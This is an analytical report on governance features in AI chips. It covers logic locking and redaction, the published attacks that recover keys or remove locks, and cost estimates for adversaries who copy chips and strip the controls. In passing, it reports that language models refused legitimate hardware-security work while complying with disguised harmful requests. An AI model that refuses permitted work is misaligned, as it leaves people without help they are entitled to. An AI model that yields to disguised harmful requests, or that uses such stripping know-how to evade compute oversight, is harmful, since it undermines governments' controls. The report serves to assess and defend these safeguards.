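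Petrie and Aarne propose reprogrammable chips for the guarantee processor because anyone could inspect a published configuration and the chips' regular structure may make hidden changes easier to spot. Publishing the configuration would help inspectors trust the chip, but it would also give the missing function to anyone copying the chip. A secret key is easier to reconcile with openness because the designer can publish the circuit without the key.

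Reprogrammable logic is larger and slower than equivalent fixed gates, and O'Gara and colleagues recommend it only where performance and other constraints allow. A designer would probably avoid using it for multipliers, which take up much of the chip and need to run fast. It is more practical for small control functions, but those may be simple enough for someone copying the chip to redesign. The designer also has to deliver the configuration to every genuine chip, which creates opportunities to steal it.

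In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency tried to withhold a function of the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones. Clipper had a backdoor that let government agencies listen to calls if they could show they had the authority. The agency classified the chip's cipher, Skipjack, partly so that nobody could build compatible devices without the backdoor. This is a close precedent for redaction, because the government feared copies that would keep the encryption and drop the backdoor.

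But classifying Skipjack could only stop others from making devices that worked with Clipper. Two people who wanted a private call could both use another cipher. Someone copying AI chips is in a similar position, because the copied chips have to run the copier's software and communicate with each other but seldom need to work with anyone else's hardware. O'Gara and colleagues report that privacy concerns and technical weaknesses kept Clipper from being widely used. Clipper therefore offers little evidence about how long a classified function would stay secret if many people wanted to copy it. The agency declassified Skipjack in 1998.

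### Why security engineers prefer isolation

Entanglement conflicts with the common practice in hardware security of putting sensitive functions in a small, separate module. Security experts in at least six of the 18 interviews conducted for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) favoured chip regions dedicated to security, because simpler regions are easier to secure. Nvidia's processors instead use a system processor with broader duties. Like these experts, O'Gara and colleagues suggest a narrower approach, running monitoring and enforcement on a few trusted components so that engineers have fewer to defend.

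Isolating the feature also helps inspectors. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, which inspectors have to remove and scan to verify the chip. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by scanning only a known security module. If thousands of blocks were mixed with the core logic, inspectors might have to examine most of the chip, and the designer would have to reveal more trade secrets to help them interpret the scans. Petrie and Aarne also warn that deep integration would make the feature harder for outsiders to audit and harder to move to other accelerators.

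Another reason for caution is that manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in a chip's circuits after they make it. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An isolated module can have flaws too, but engineers can test it more thoroughly and reuse it once they trust it. The loss of performance from deeper integration could also put designers off. One expert told Baker and colleagues that it is "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security.

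These arguments for isolating the module are strong if the opponent has finished chips or if rival states need to trust the same hardware, but they don't make the module any harder to leave out of a copied design. Governments that worry mostly about smuggled chips should probably accept that weakness, because an exploitable flaw in every genuine chip would do more damage than a slightly cheaper copy.

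A designer could combine the two approaches by putting the licence checker and its secret in a small isolated module that releases a value only with a valid licence, and making functions across the core depend on that value. Engineers could then check the module by itself, while a copier who removed it would lack the value. Baker and colleagues point out that a security module could be a decoy, so inspectors would also have to confirm that the rest of the chip depends on it.

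## What attacks on logic locking show about entanglement

In logic locking, a circuit's useful functions depend on a secret value. Researchers have been proposing and breaking locks since 2008, usually assuming a dishonest foundry that might make extra copies of a customer's chip or sell its design. The foundry has a layout or netlist and wants to make it work without the owner's permission. Someone stripping a governance feature has much the same goal, so this research is the best available test of whether entanglement can make a stolen design useless.

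### A lock with one key bit

*A Novel Topology-Guided Attack and Its Countermeasure Towards Secure Logic Locking* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2020) explains locking with a circuit of two AND gates. An AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. One gate combines X1 and X2, and the other combines the result with X3, so the output Y is 1 only when all three inputs are 1.

To lock the circuit, the designer puts an XOR gate on the wire between the two AND gates and connects its other input to a key bit, *k*. The XOR gate passes the signal unchanged if *k* is 0 and inverts it if *k* is 1. The circuit now computes

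Y = X3 AND ((X1 AND X2) XOR *k*).

| X1 | X2 | X3 | Y with the right key (*k* = 0) | Y with the wrong key (*k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The wrong key gives a wrong answer whenever X3 is 1, which is half the time. If designers always added XOR gates in this way, anyone reading the netlist would know the right key was 0. A designer can prevent this by also inverting the output of the first AND gate, which makes 1 the right key without changing how the XOR gate looks.

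The 2022 tutorial *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* describes locking as adding extra functions to a design, only some of which are useful. A circuit with 128 key bits can contain up to 2¹²⁸ different functions, and only the owner is supposed to know which one is right.

However, anyone with a working chip can find the small circuit's key by testing one input. When all three inputs are 1, the chip outputs 1, and only *k* = 0 can produce that output. Researchers call an unlocked chip used in this way an oracle.

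### The SAT attack

The earliest scheme, EPIC (2008), inserts XOR gates like this one at random places in a finished netlist. Its designers claimed that someone with only the locked netlist could not check a guessed key.

In 2015 two teams showed that an attacker who also had an oracle could find the key. Their method, the SAT attack, uses a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The solver picks inputs for which the remaining keys give different outputs, and the oracle's output rules out every key that doesn't match it. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (El Massad, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports that relatively few oracle outputs were enough to recover keys of up to 128 bits. According to *Functional Analysis Attacks on Logic Locking* (Sirone and Subramanyan, 2018), the attack defeated every locking technique known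 at the time.

The attack works well on these locks because their wrong keys cause frequent errors. In the three-input circuit, half of all inputs would show that the wrong key is wrong. A designer who wants an unlicensed chip to be useless wants frequent errors, but these also help the attacker eliminate keys.

### Locks that an attacker could remove

The next schemes, including SARLock and Anti-SAT, made the circuit give wrong outputs on only one or a few inputs for each wrong key. Each oracle query then eliminates very few keys, so the number of queries needed grows exponentially with key length.

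But a lock that rarely causes errors barely impairs the chip. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) explains that modified SAT attacks can stop early with an approximate key that causes almost no errors in normal use. Someone making accelerators for their own use could probably accept those errors.

Anti-SAT also had a structural weakness. *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact* (Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, 2021) explains that Anti-SAT's locking module outputs a constant 0 when the key is correct. In a removal attack, an attacker replaces the whole module with a 0 and recovers the original circuit without learning the key. A single governance block is easy to strip for the same reason.

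### Locks that damage the circuit when removed

Stripped-functionality locking was meant to stop removal attacks. The designer changes the core circuit so that it gives wrong outputs for some inputs, then adds a separate unit that corrects those outputs when given the right key. Someone who deletes the unit is left with a faulty circuit, which is what entanglement is supposed to achieve.

In Sirone and Subramanyan's example, a circuit has four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and should output 1 if *d* is 1 or if at least two of the others are 1. The designer chooses one input pattern to protect, 1001, and changes the circuit to give the wrong answer for it. The restoring unit compares each input pattern with its key and flips the output when they match. If the key is 1001, the flip corrects the wrong answer. With any other key, the circuit is wrong for two of the 16 patterns, the protected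 one and the one that matches the wrong key.

The weakness is that the changed circuit needs logic to detect the protected pattern and give a wrong output for it, and that pattern is the key. Sirone and Subramanyan developed the functional analysis attacks, or FALL, which search the netlist for traces of this logic. They assumed that the attacker knew which locking scheme the designer had used and how it was set up. FALL defeated 65 of 80 test circuits locked with SFLL-HD, a common version of the scheme. In 58 of the 65, it narrowed the possibilities to a single key, so the attacker did not need an oracle.

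They also built a tool that uses an oracle to check whether a suspected key is right. It worked on all the circuits they examined, including ones that resist the SAT attack, and it can check guesses from any source. That makes unreliable guesses more useful, including those from language models. Efe and colleagues found that one such model inferred the keys of six public locks from the netlist in 39 of 60 replies.

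FALL did not cover SFLL-flex, a more flexible version of stripped-functionality locking that can leave almost no structural traces. But Liu and colleagues report that a different attack later located the protected patterns in many test circuits by measuring how sensitive the output was to small changes in the input.

Someone copying an accelerator might not need any of these attacks. Suppose the designer protects one 32-bit pattern in each multiplier, and the copier deletes the restoring unit. If inputs were random, the multipliers would be wrong about once in 4.3 billion calculations. A chip that did 500 trillion multiplications a second would make more than 100,000 errors a second. This might hardly affect a neural network if each error were small, but it could ruin a training run if an error turned an ordinary number into an enormous one. The damage from removal depends on which inputs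 and which output bits the designer chose.

### The trade-off between damage and resistance

Liu and colleagues argue that every locking scheme has to trade the damage from a wrong key against resistance to the SAT attack, and they offer a mathematical proof. The trade-off is easiest to see in SFLL-flex. If the designer protects *c* patterns of *b* bits each, a wrong key corrupts a share *c* ÷ 2^*b* of the inputs. When *c* is a power of two, the SAT attack finds the right key within *q* questions to the oracle with probability

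*q* × (*c* ÷ 2^*b*).

The attacker's chance of success is the number of questions times the error rate. If a wrong key corrupts one multiplication in a million, the attacker has an even chance after 500,000 questions, compared with 500 if it corrupts one in a thousand. The solver can also take a long time on each question if the circuit is complicated.

To see how much damage a lock causes in practice, Liu and colleagues simulated a 32-bit 80386 processor with a locked multiplier. They ran nine general programs and five machine-learning tests on it. No setting of SFLL-flex both resisted the SAT attack and seriously disrupted the programs. They were particularly concerned about machine learning because neural networks often tolerate small errors.

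Liu and colleagues' solution, Strong Anti-SAT, concentrates the errors on the inputs that matter most to the programs, so even a low average error rate can cause serious damage. In one version, removing the lock leaves the circuit wrong on those inputs. They report that Strong Anti-SAT resists the SAT attack better than SFLL while causing about as much damage.

This approach seems promising for accelerators, where some numbers, such as zero, are much more common than others. But the designer must predict which inputs will matter for software that may not exist yet. A copier who controls the software might be able to avoid some of those inputs, for instance by rescaling the numbers.

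### Meerkat and the limits of proof

El Massad and colleagues found that even the early locks leaked information to an attacker without an oracle. Designers normally use software to simplify a circuit before locking it, so the locked netlist still reflects an efficient implementation of the original function. In a small example with two key bits, three of the four possible keys would produce functions that the software would have built with fewer gates, so the fourth key must be the right one.

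The attack recovered a significant fraction of the key bits for two locking schemes on eight large test circuits. It was not guaranteed to recover the whole key, so an attacker might have to find the remaining bits another way.

El Massad and colleagues responded with the first formal definition of security for logic locking. A locked netlist is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it about the key or about which of its possible functions the designer intended. They then designed a scheme, Meerkat, and proved that it meets the definition. Meerkat locks a design before software turns it into gates. It uses a standard form, the reduced ordered binary decision diagram, which is identical for every description of the same function, so an attacker can't infer the original from the structure.

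The proof applies only to an attacker who has no working chip and considers every function the netlist could compute equally likely. Someone who knows that a circuit should multiply can reject every key that makes it do anything else. Decision diagrams for multiplication also grow exponentially with the length of the numbers, so Meerkat would be hard to apply to the multipliers that take up much of an AI chip.

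Cryptographic theory also limits how well any method can hide what a circuit does. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no general method can disguise every program so that its text reveals nothing beyond what someone could learn by running it. The result also applies to circuits, but it does not show that a given function is impossible to hide.

Cryptographers have since constructed a weaker kind of disguise, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two circuits are the same size and compute the same function, their disguised versions are impossible to tell apart in practice. But the disguised circuits are far too large and slow for an accelerator. Even a perfect disguise could make a licence check harder to remove, but it couldn't stop a copier from building the circuit unchanged, and the copy would work unless it also needed a secret from outside.

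### Recent locks and language models

Researchers are still proposing new locking schemes and finding flaws in them. SCONE, published in 2025, gives a locked circuit extra inputs calculated from the original ones. Its designers expected a circuit with *n* ordinary and *m* extra inputs to force an attacker to search 2^(*n*+*m*) possibilities. *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking* (Saha, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number is still 2^*n*, because the ordinary inputs determine the extra ones.

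When the chip itself calculated the extra inputs, Saha and colleagues recovered the calculation exactly in every test, including one on the ARM Cortex-M0, a small commercial processor. They did not recover the key, so the attack removes a layer of protection but doesn't fully break the lock. They also proposed a more complicated calculation that resisted their attack and the other attacks SCONE's designers had considered.

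Language models can now write locks, but this hasn't made the locks much stronger. In *Can Agents Secure Hardware?* (April 2026), Ghimire, Mirfasihi and colleagues had three models choose where and how to lock eight standard test circuits with keys of 8, 16 and 32 bits. All 72 locked circuits worked with the right key, but an oracle-based attack recovered the key every time. The attack needed an average of eight to ten oracle queries, depending on the model.

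This test is weak evidence about the strongest locks because its keys were short. An 8-bit key has only 256 possible values, which a computer could try one by one. The models, GPT-5 and two small open ones, were also well behind the best available by late 2026. The test does show that models can produce valid locks automatically, which could make it easier for a designer to use many different ones.

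Attackers can use the same automation. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) describes LockForge, a group of agents that reads academic papers on locking schemes and writes working code for them. The paper also reviews tests in which models refused legitimate hardware-security work but gave almost no resistance to disguised harmful requests. The safety training of commercial models probably couldn't stop a copier on its own.

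### What redaction costs

Redaction, which leaves part of the circuit out of the layout, removes more information than adding key gates does. Dasgupta, Paria and Bhunia (2026) point out in *CIPHR* that earlier redaction research concentrated on attackers with an oracle and neglected those who compare the redacted design with a library of known ones. They list seven of eight earlier methods as vulnerable to LATTE, an attack of the second kind. The older methods hid what individual pieces of logic did but left the connections between them largely unchanged.

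CIPHR varies the connections as well and adds dummy inputs and logic, so that the redacted circuit looks less like the original. Its designers report that it resists LATTE. They did not test it against attackers with an oracle, but relied on the claimed resistance of the method it extends. They acknowledge that other researchers have used SAT solvers to attack another form of redaction, which puts whole modules into a block of reprogrammable logic.

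The protection requires much more area and power. Dasgupta and colleagues tested CIPHR on six modules averaging about 7,700 cells each and redacted all the logic in them. The average overhead was 5.85 to 9.22 times the original area, depending on the settings, and about 15 to 23 times the original power.

A designer would therefore redact only a small part of an accelerator. At these rates, redacting 1% of an H100's 814 square millimetres would add about 48 to 75 square millimetres, making the chip too big to print in one exposure. Redacting 0.1% is more realistic because it would add only 5 to 8 square millimetres, but it would leave less for the copier to reconstruct. Specially designed cells could reduce the overhead. For the other form of redaction, Knechtel and colleagues describe a tool that cuts the overhead by a factor of up to 3.3.

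### The defenders' replies

The SAT attack needs an oracle, a working copy of the chip, which the attacker may not have. Zhang and colleagues note that chips for critical or defence uses are unlikely to reach the open market soon after manufacture. El Massad and colleagues add that no working copy exists when a foundry makes a chip for the first time. But AI companies buy accelerators in large numbers, so a copier can probably get one once sales begin. The lack of an oracle would therefore mostly delay someone who stole a design before its release.

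Attacks that need no oracle weaken this reply further. Zhang and colleagues developed one that exploits repetition. If a designer locks one copy of a common piece of logic but not another, an attacker can compare the two and infer the key. The attack recovered most key bits on two standard sets of test circuits, taking seconds per bit on average. An AI accelerator contains many identical computing units, so a designer would have to lock all of them consistently. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar defence that puts key gates in every repeated instance.

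Another defense is to restrict access to the chip's test circuits. Factories use these circuits to set and read values inside the chip, and the usual SAT attack depends on them. Without them, an attacker sees only the whole chip's outputs, which makes it harder to test a small piece of logic separately. The restriction also makes it harder for the designer to diagnose faults in genuine chips.

Restricted test access probably protects an accelerator's control logic better than its arithmetic. Anyone who can run software on the chip can send numbers to the multipliers and read the results. The circuits that schedule work or move data between memories are less exposed, because someone running software can observe only their combined effect.

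Defenders can also use larger keys, but key length is a poor measure of strength. *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (Thornton, 2026) presents a way to count exactly how many keys remain possible after some oracle queries. If a 64-bit key has only 2²⁰ possible values left, 20 bits of uncertainty remain. Across 70 publicly available locked circuits, the remaining uncertainty was always smaller than the advertised key length. Dasgupta and colleagues similarly admit that using a longer configuration in redaction does not exponentially increase security against attackers with an oracle.

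Most locking research also assumes that the attacker won't open a working chip and read signals from inside it. Liu and colleagues justify this by pointing to shields that can counter such probing. The assumption is doubtful if the attacker is a state with a failure-analysis laboratory. A locked circuit needs its key the whole time it runs, so the attacker can search a running chip for it. One success would unlock every copy of the design, which makes laboratory work much more worthwhile than it is for tampering with finished chips one by one.

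Designers' own tests can make locks look stronger than they are. In *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security*, Tan, Karri and colleagues (2020) describe an exercise they organised in which some teams locked circuits and others attacked them. They found several shortcomings in locking techniques and in how researchers evaluated them. An assessor should trust a lock that has withstood years of attacks by independent teams more than one that has only passed its designers' own tests.

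### From test circuits to accelerators

How much a lock adds to *R*, the extra cost of stripping, depends first on what the adversary has.

| Holding | What the lock adds to stripping |
|---|---|
| RTL from before the designer added the lock | Almost nothing, because the intended function is readable |
| Locked netlist and the key | Almost nothing, because the copier can build the key into the copy |
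| Locked netlist and a working chip | The work of recovering or approximating the key, or replacing the locked functions |
| Locked netlist alone | The same work with less information, and a harder job of checking the result |

Many locking tools add the lock to the netlist, so a thief who takes the original RTL gets an unlocked design. As with redaction, the designer has to keep the source code for the protected functions separate.

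The published attacks were tested on circuits far smaller than an accelerator. Attack time can grow much faster than circuit size, so the short times reported for small circuits don't reliably predict how long an attack on an accelerator would take.

But the attacker can work on one part of the chip at a time. Saha and colleagues explain that structural attacks usually isolate the protected region before analysing it. The size of the locked region, and how many other circuits affect it, may therefore matter more than the size of the chip. If a chip contains 144 copies of the same locked unit, the attacker may need to solve only one of them.

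Multipliers are an exception to the usual pattern. Zhang and colleagues report that the SAT attack fails on c6288, a standard test circuit that implements a 16-bit multiplier, while their own attack succeeds. Accelerators have many multipliers, so some of their logic may be naturally resistant to the SAT attack. But multipliers are among the easiest functions for a copier to replace.

Locking probably adds the most work for an adversary when it protects undocumented control logic, the adversary has only a netlist or layout, and the designer restricts test access. None of the attacks described here was carried out on a commercial AI accelerator, so there is no direct measurement of how many months locking would add. The attacks on other circuits suggest that an assessor shouldn't assume an attack on an accelerator would be impossible.

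A copier would also want to check a recovered key before paying for masks. With an oracle, they could compare its outputs with those of a simulation of the unlocked design. Without one, they could simulate the design running a small neural network and see whether the results made sense. This would probably reveal a wrong key that causes frequent errors. It could miss one that causes rare errors, but those would often do too little damage to make the copied chips useless.

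## Adding up the cost and comparing it with other routes

An assessor can estimate *R*, the added cost of stripping, by adding up its parts:

*R* = *L* + *A* + *V* + *p* × *S*

*L* is the cost of locating the feature, including any netlist analysis that a plain copy would not need. *A* is the cost of altering the design and repairing whatever depended on the feature, and *V* is the cost of re-testing the altered design. *p* is the extra chance that the first chips fail because of the stripping, and *S* is the cost of the respin if they do. The formula excludes porting, wafers and memory because every copier pays for them.

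Delay is also left out, and the assessor should record it in months. How much each month of delay matters depends on why the adversary wants the chips.

*p* is the easiest term to get wrong, because it covers only the respins that the port would not have needed anyway. Siemens found that the vast majority of projects went through several rounds of manufacture, so *p* should be well below the overall chance of a respin. But a stripping fault that survives the first respin would cost *S* again.

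Masks make up most of *S*. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* puts the cost of a mask set above $10 million at 7 nanometres and forecasts about $40 million at 3 nanometres. The cases below use $25 million for a 7-nanometre respin, including engineering and test wafers.

### Three worked cases

The first adversary is a state that holds the full RTL and test suite and has a 7-nanometre-class fab. The second is a licensee that received the cores from its licensor as fixed layout, with the governance block inside them, already fitted to the fab that will make the copy. The third is a group that holds a locked layout leaked from a foundry but doesn't have the key, and has to port the layout. This group can buy a working chip but can't use its test circuits.

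All the inputs are invented. Labour is in engineer-months at $25,000 each, and the brackets give a range.

| Input | State with RTL | Licensee with fixed blocks | Group with locked layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating | 1 (0.25–3) | 36 (12–120) | 60 (24–240) |
| Altering and repairing | 6 (3–24) | 24 (12–72) | 240 (60–1,200) |
| Re-testing | 24 (12–60) | 60 (24–180) | 180 (60–720) |
| Added chance of a respin | 5% (1–20%) | 20% (5–50%) | 40% (15–80%) |
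| Cost of a respin | $25M ($15M–50M) | $25M ($15M–50M) | $25M ($15M–50M) |
| ***R*** | **$2M ($0.5M–12M)** | **$8M ($2M–34M)** | **$22M ($6M–94M)** |
| Delay, without a respin | 1 month (0–3) | 6 months (3–15) | 12 months (6–36) |

The ends of each range for *R* assume that everything goes well or badly at once, so the true figure is more likely to be near the middle.

For the state, the chance of a respin affects *R* most. Raising it from 1% to 20% increases *R* from about $1 million to $5.8 million, while no other input on its own takes *R* above $3.3 million. Locating the block hardly affects *R*, because the state can read the source. Re-testing takes up most of the labour, which is plausible for a small edit to a finished design. Even on ordinary projects, testing takes about half the total time, according to Siemens EDA.

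The chance of a respin also has the largest effect on the licensee's *R*, which ranges from about $4 million to $16 million as that chance varies. The licensee has to read and edit a layout that it could otherwise send to the fab unchanged, and it has no tests for the inside of the cores. If the licensor had put the governance block outside the cores, where the licensee has the RTL, the licensee's result would be close to the state's.

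For the group with the locked layout, the largest uncertainty is how much work it takes to recover the key or replace the locked functions. Varying that input alone moves *R* between about $18 million and $46 million. It also depends more than any other input on the designer's choices, since a locked multiplier is much easier to replace than an undocumented scheduler.

Delay could cost more than all of this. Suppose 100,000 accelerators are worth $20,000 each and lose 30% of their value a year as better chips appear. A six-month delay would then cost about $330 million, some 40 times the licensee's *R*. A state that wanted a reserve of chips for a later emergency would care much less about the delay. The adversary can avoid part of it by having some engineers remove the feature while others port the design, although faults are then harder to trace.

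### The most that entanglement can add

An adversary who finds a design too expensive to copy and strip can design an accelerator instead. Let *C* be the cost of a copy that keeps the governance feature, and *F* the cost of a fresh design that is about as useful. Copying makes sense only if *C* + *R* is less than *F*, so the largest *R* that affects the decision is

*F* − *C*.

Entanglement that pushes *R* beyond this ceiling changes nothing, because the adversary has already switched to the other route.

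Published figures for *F* vary a lot. The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimated in 2018 that designing a 5-nanometre chip would cost $542 million. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* points out that IBS's estimates for older processes fell steeply as those processes matured. Discounting the estimates for newer processes in the same way gives about $280 million at 5 nanometres and $160 million at 7. The article cites Innovium, a start-up that built its first chip with $150 million. When Innovium was sold, it was on its third generation of chips, had raised $402 million in total and had $145 million left.

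*Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that developing an advanced chip costs over $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months, usually starting from an existing design. Krishna, Krishna and Chin work for Verkor, which develops AI agents for chip design, so they have an interest in a high estimate. Semiconductor Engineering's lower figures seem a better guide to the cost of a 7-nanometre accelerator for the copier's own use.

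With *F* at $160 million and an invented $80 million for *C*, the ceiling on *R* is $80 million. All three central estimates of *R* are well below that, so each of these adversaries would still copy. Only the high end of the range for the locked layout exceeds it. If the port cost $120 million instead, the ceiling would fall to $40 million, and a moderately difficult lock could change the decision.

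Fresh designs also carry more risk. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, a summary of an older survey in the Siemens series, reports that reused blocks cause fewer functional flaws than errors in new design work. This raises *F* somewhat and makes copying more attractive. But *F* is the right comparison only for an adversary that has the skill to design an accelerator but has none of its own. For others, the ceiling depends on the cheapest route available to them.

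### Home-grown accelerators

China, which has the only realistic non-participating fab, already has its own accelerators. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, nearly double the 2025 total. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are also increasing production of their own chips.

Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. The Ascend 950DT has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100, though comparable memory bandwidth. Using a model of memory supply, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s in arithmetic performance, less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the most favourable end of the estimated range, the figure is only 6%.

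A stolen Nvidia design is less attractive than one might expect from such a gap, because the thief can't steal TSMC's process with it. An H100 cut down to fit one exposure at 7-nanometre density would keep about 100 of its 144 computing units, according to the earlier estimate. If it also ran 20% slower (an invented figure), it would have about 55% of the H100's performance, roughly matching an Ascend 950DT. Splitting the design across two dies would preserve more performance.

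Newer designs would lose more from being made at SMIC. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips, and expects a twofold gap to last through 2030. A Rubin chip copied at SMIC would therefore need about twice the silicon area. The copier would still benefit from Nvidia's better arrangement of the circuits, but not from TSMC's denser transistors.

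A copy also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI considers the main limit on Huawei's production. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends would use Chinese-made memory of this type. Half of the total would use a slower kind, and most of the rest would depend on a foreign stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Even 240,000 may be too high, because *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was producing high-bandwidth memory in volume. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that smugglers bring the memory in through Hong Kong and inside decoy processors, and that Huawei has told some clients to find their own.

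As long as memory is the constraint, a copied accelerator mostly replaces a domestic one, so the copy's value to the state depends on how much computing it gets from each gigabyte. An H100 uses 80 gigabytes, and the version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects in 2026 uses 96. The cut-down copy would provide about a third more arithmetic per gigabyte than the 950DT, and a copy at full H100 speed about 2.4 times as much. The state would have to weigh this advantage against the work of porting and the risk of a failed first chip.

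The advantage may not last. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* (2026) reports that Huawei has moved its Ascend 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter and plans further generations in 2028 and 2029, each of which should roughly double the computing power of the last. Epoch AI still expects Huawei to trail Nvidia by three to four years until at least 2030. But if porting and stripping an H100 took two years, the cut-down chip would compete with the Ascend 970 rather than the 950.

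### Software as a reason to copy

The better reason to copy an Nvidia chip is that the copy would run software written for Nvidia chips. Most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help the Chinese company DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

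Software is also expensive to create. IBS estimates that it accounts for about $314 million of the cost of designing a large 2-nanometre chip, twice as much as testing the design (Tom's Hardware, *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*). IBS's headline figures tend to be high, but software makes up a large share of the cost, and someone who designs a new chip has most of the software still to write.

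Let *W* be what compatibility is worth to the adversary, in rewriting and lost time avoided. The ceiling then becomes

*F* + *W* − *C*.

If *W* is $100 million, an invented figure, the ceiling for an adversary with no accelerator of its own rises from $80 million to $180 million. Compatibility makes copying more attractive, so a designer can add more entanglement before the adversary gives up on the design.

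The result is different for a state that already has an accelerator. It has already spent *F*, so copying is worthwhile only if *R* is less than *W* − *C*, which is $20 million on these figures. A state with full RTL would still copy, because its *R* is about $2 million. If it had only the locked layout, *R* would be $22 million and it probably wouldn't copy. If *W* were less than $80 million, it wouldn't copy in either case, and the governance feature would make no difference.

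Compatibility would also be imperfect. The copy would need Nvidia's drivers and firmware, modified for fewer computing units, different links and the missing keys. Nvidia could block later versions of its software from running on unrecognised chips. The copier could keep using an old version, but would gradually lose access to new libraries.

*W* seems to be falling in China, at least for running finished models. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Ascend and CANN, and that Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud offered it within hours of its release in April. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in one data centre, but that leading Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia chips to train models. Compatibility is therefore probably worth most to someone who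 wants the copies for training.

### Smuggled chips and rented computing

A group that cannot design an accelerator can still buy one. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities and journalists detect. Trade records offer some further support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

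Smuggled chips sell for perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case in Epoch AI's list, a broker arranged an order of 2,400 chips for $120 million, or $50,000 each. If a copied chip costs $5,000 to manufacture, including memory and packaging, on top of the $80 million port, copying without stripping would be cheaper than smuggling at that price for orders above about 1,800 chips. Adding $22 million to strip a locked layout raises the threshold to about 2,300. The governance feature would therefore change which route is cheaper only for orders between those two sizes, and the cost of the port alone would deter most small buyers.

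Large orders are difficult to fill by smuggling because supply is limited. 100,000 H100s would be about 15% of Epoch AI's central estimate for everything smuggled through 2025. Future smuggled chips may also have governance blocks that the buyer would have to defeat. Chips already smuggled have no mandated block and will remain useful for some years.

Renting avoids both problems if the renter can accept the conditions. US export controls generally allow Chinese customers to use cloud computing outside China, subject to checks on end use and sanctioned parties. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 are available to rent commercially. This rough figure covers everything on the rental market, and much less will be free at any moment.

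At an invented price of $2 an hour, renting 10,000 H100s for six months would cost about $88 million. That is less than the $102 million needed to port and strip the locked layout before any chips are made. For one large training run, renting is clearly the easier choice. A location check would not prevent this, because the chips stay where they are supposed to be. But the cloud company can see who its customer is, a meter would still count the work, and the company or its government can end the contract, so renting is of little use to someone who needs computing that nobody can switch off.

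A copying operation would also have to be large to matter nationally. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports a supply-based estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents, which includes Western cloud services, and a demand-based estimate of 2.8 million. Adding 100,000 cut-down H100s would raise either figure by about 2%. Those chips could still matter a great deal to a single project that wanted to avoid oversight.

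### When AI systems do the design work

AI tools could lower *R*, *C* and *F* together, and the effect on the decision depends on which falls fastest. The most detailed evidence comes from Verkor, which is describing its own product.

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes Verkor's first system, which took a simple processor from a 219-word brief to a finished layout in 12 hours. The layout measured 70 micrometres on each side. A second version, built on models released in April 2026, spent 80 hours on an accelerator with 5,129 arithmetic units for part of a language model's work. The accelerator would occupy an estimated 5.7 square millimetres on a 16-nanometre process, compared with 814 for an H100 on a much denser one. Krishna and colleagues tested these designs in software and fitted some to reprogrammable chips, but report no manufactured silicon.

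Two of the second system's other tasks are closer to what a copier does. In one, the agents added a function to an open-source network switch, which meant understanding and changing somebody else's RTL. The model time for this cost one-fifteenth as much as for the new accelerator. That ratio overstates the savings from editing, because the switch was a smaller design and the engineers had written very detailed instructions. In the other task, the agents moved an encryption circuit from a reprogrammable chip to a 7-nanometre design kit and restructured it to suit. This resembles porting an accelerator, but the circuit was small and digital, with none of the analogue parts that make an accelerator hard to move.

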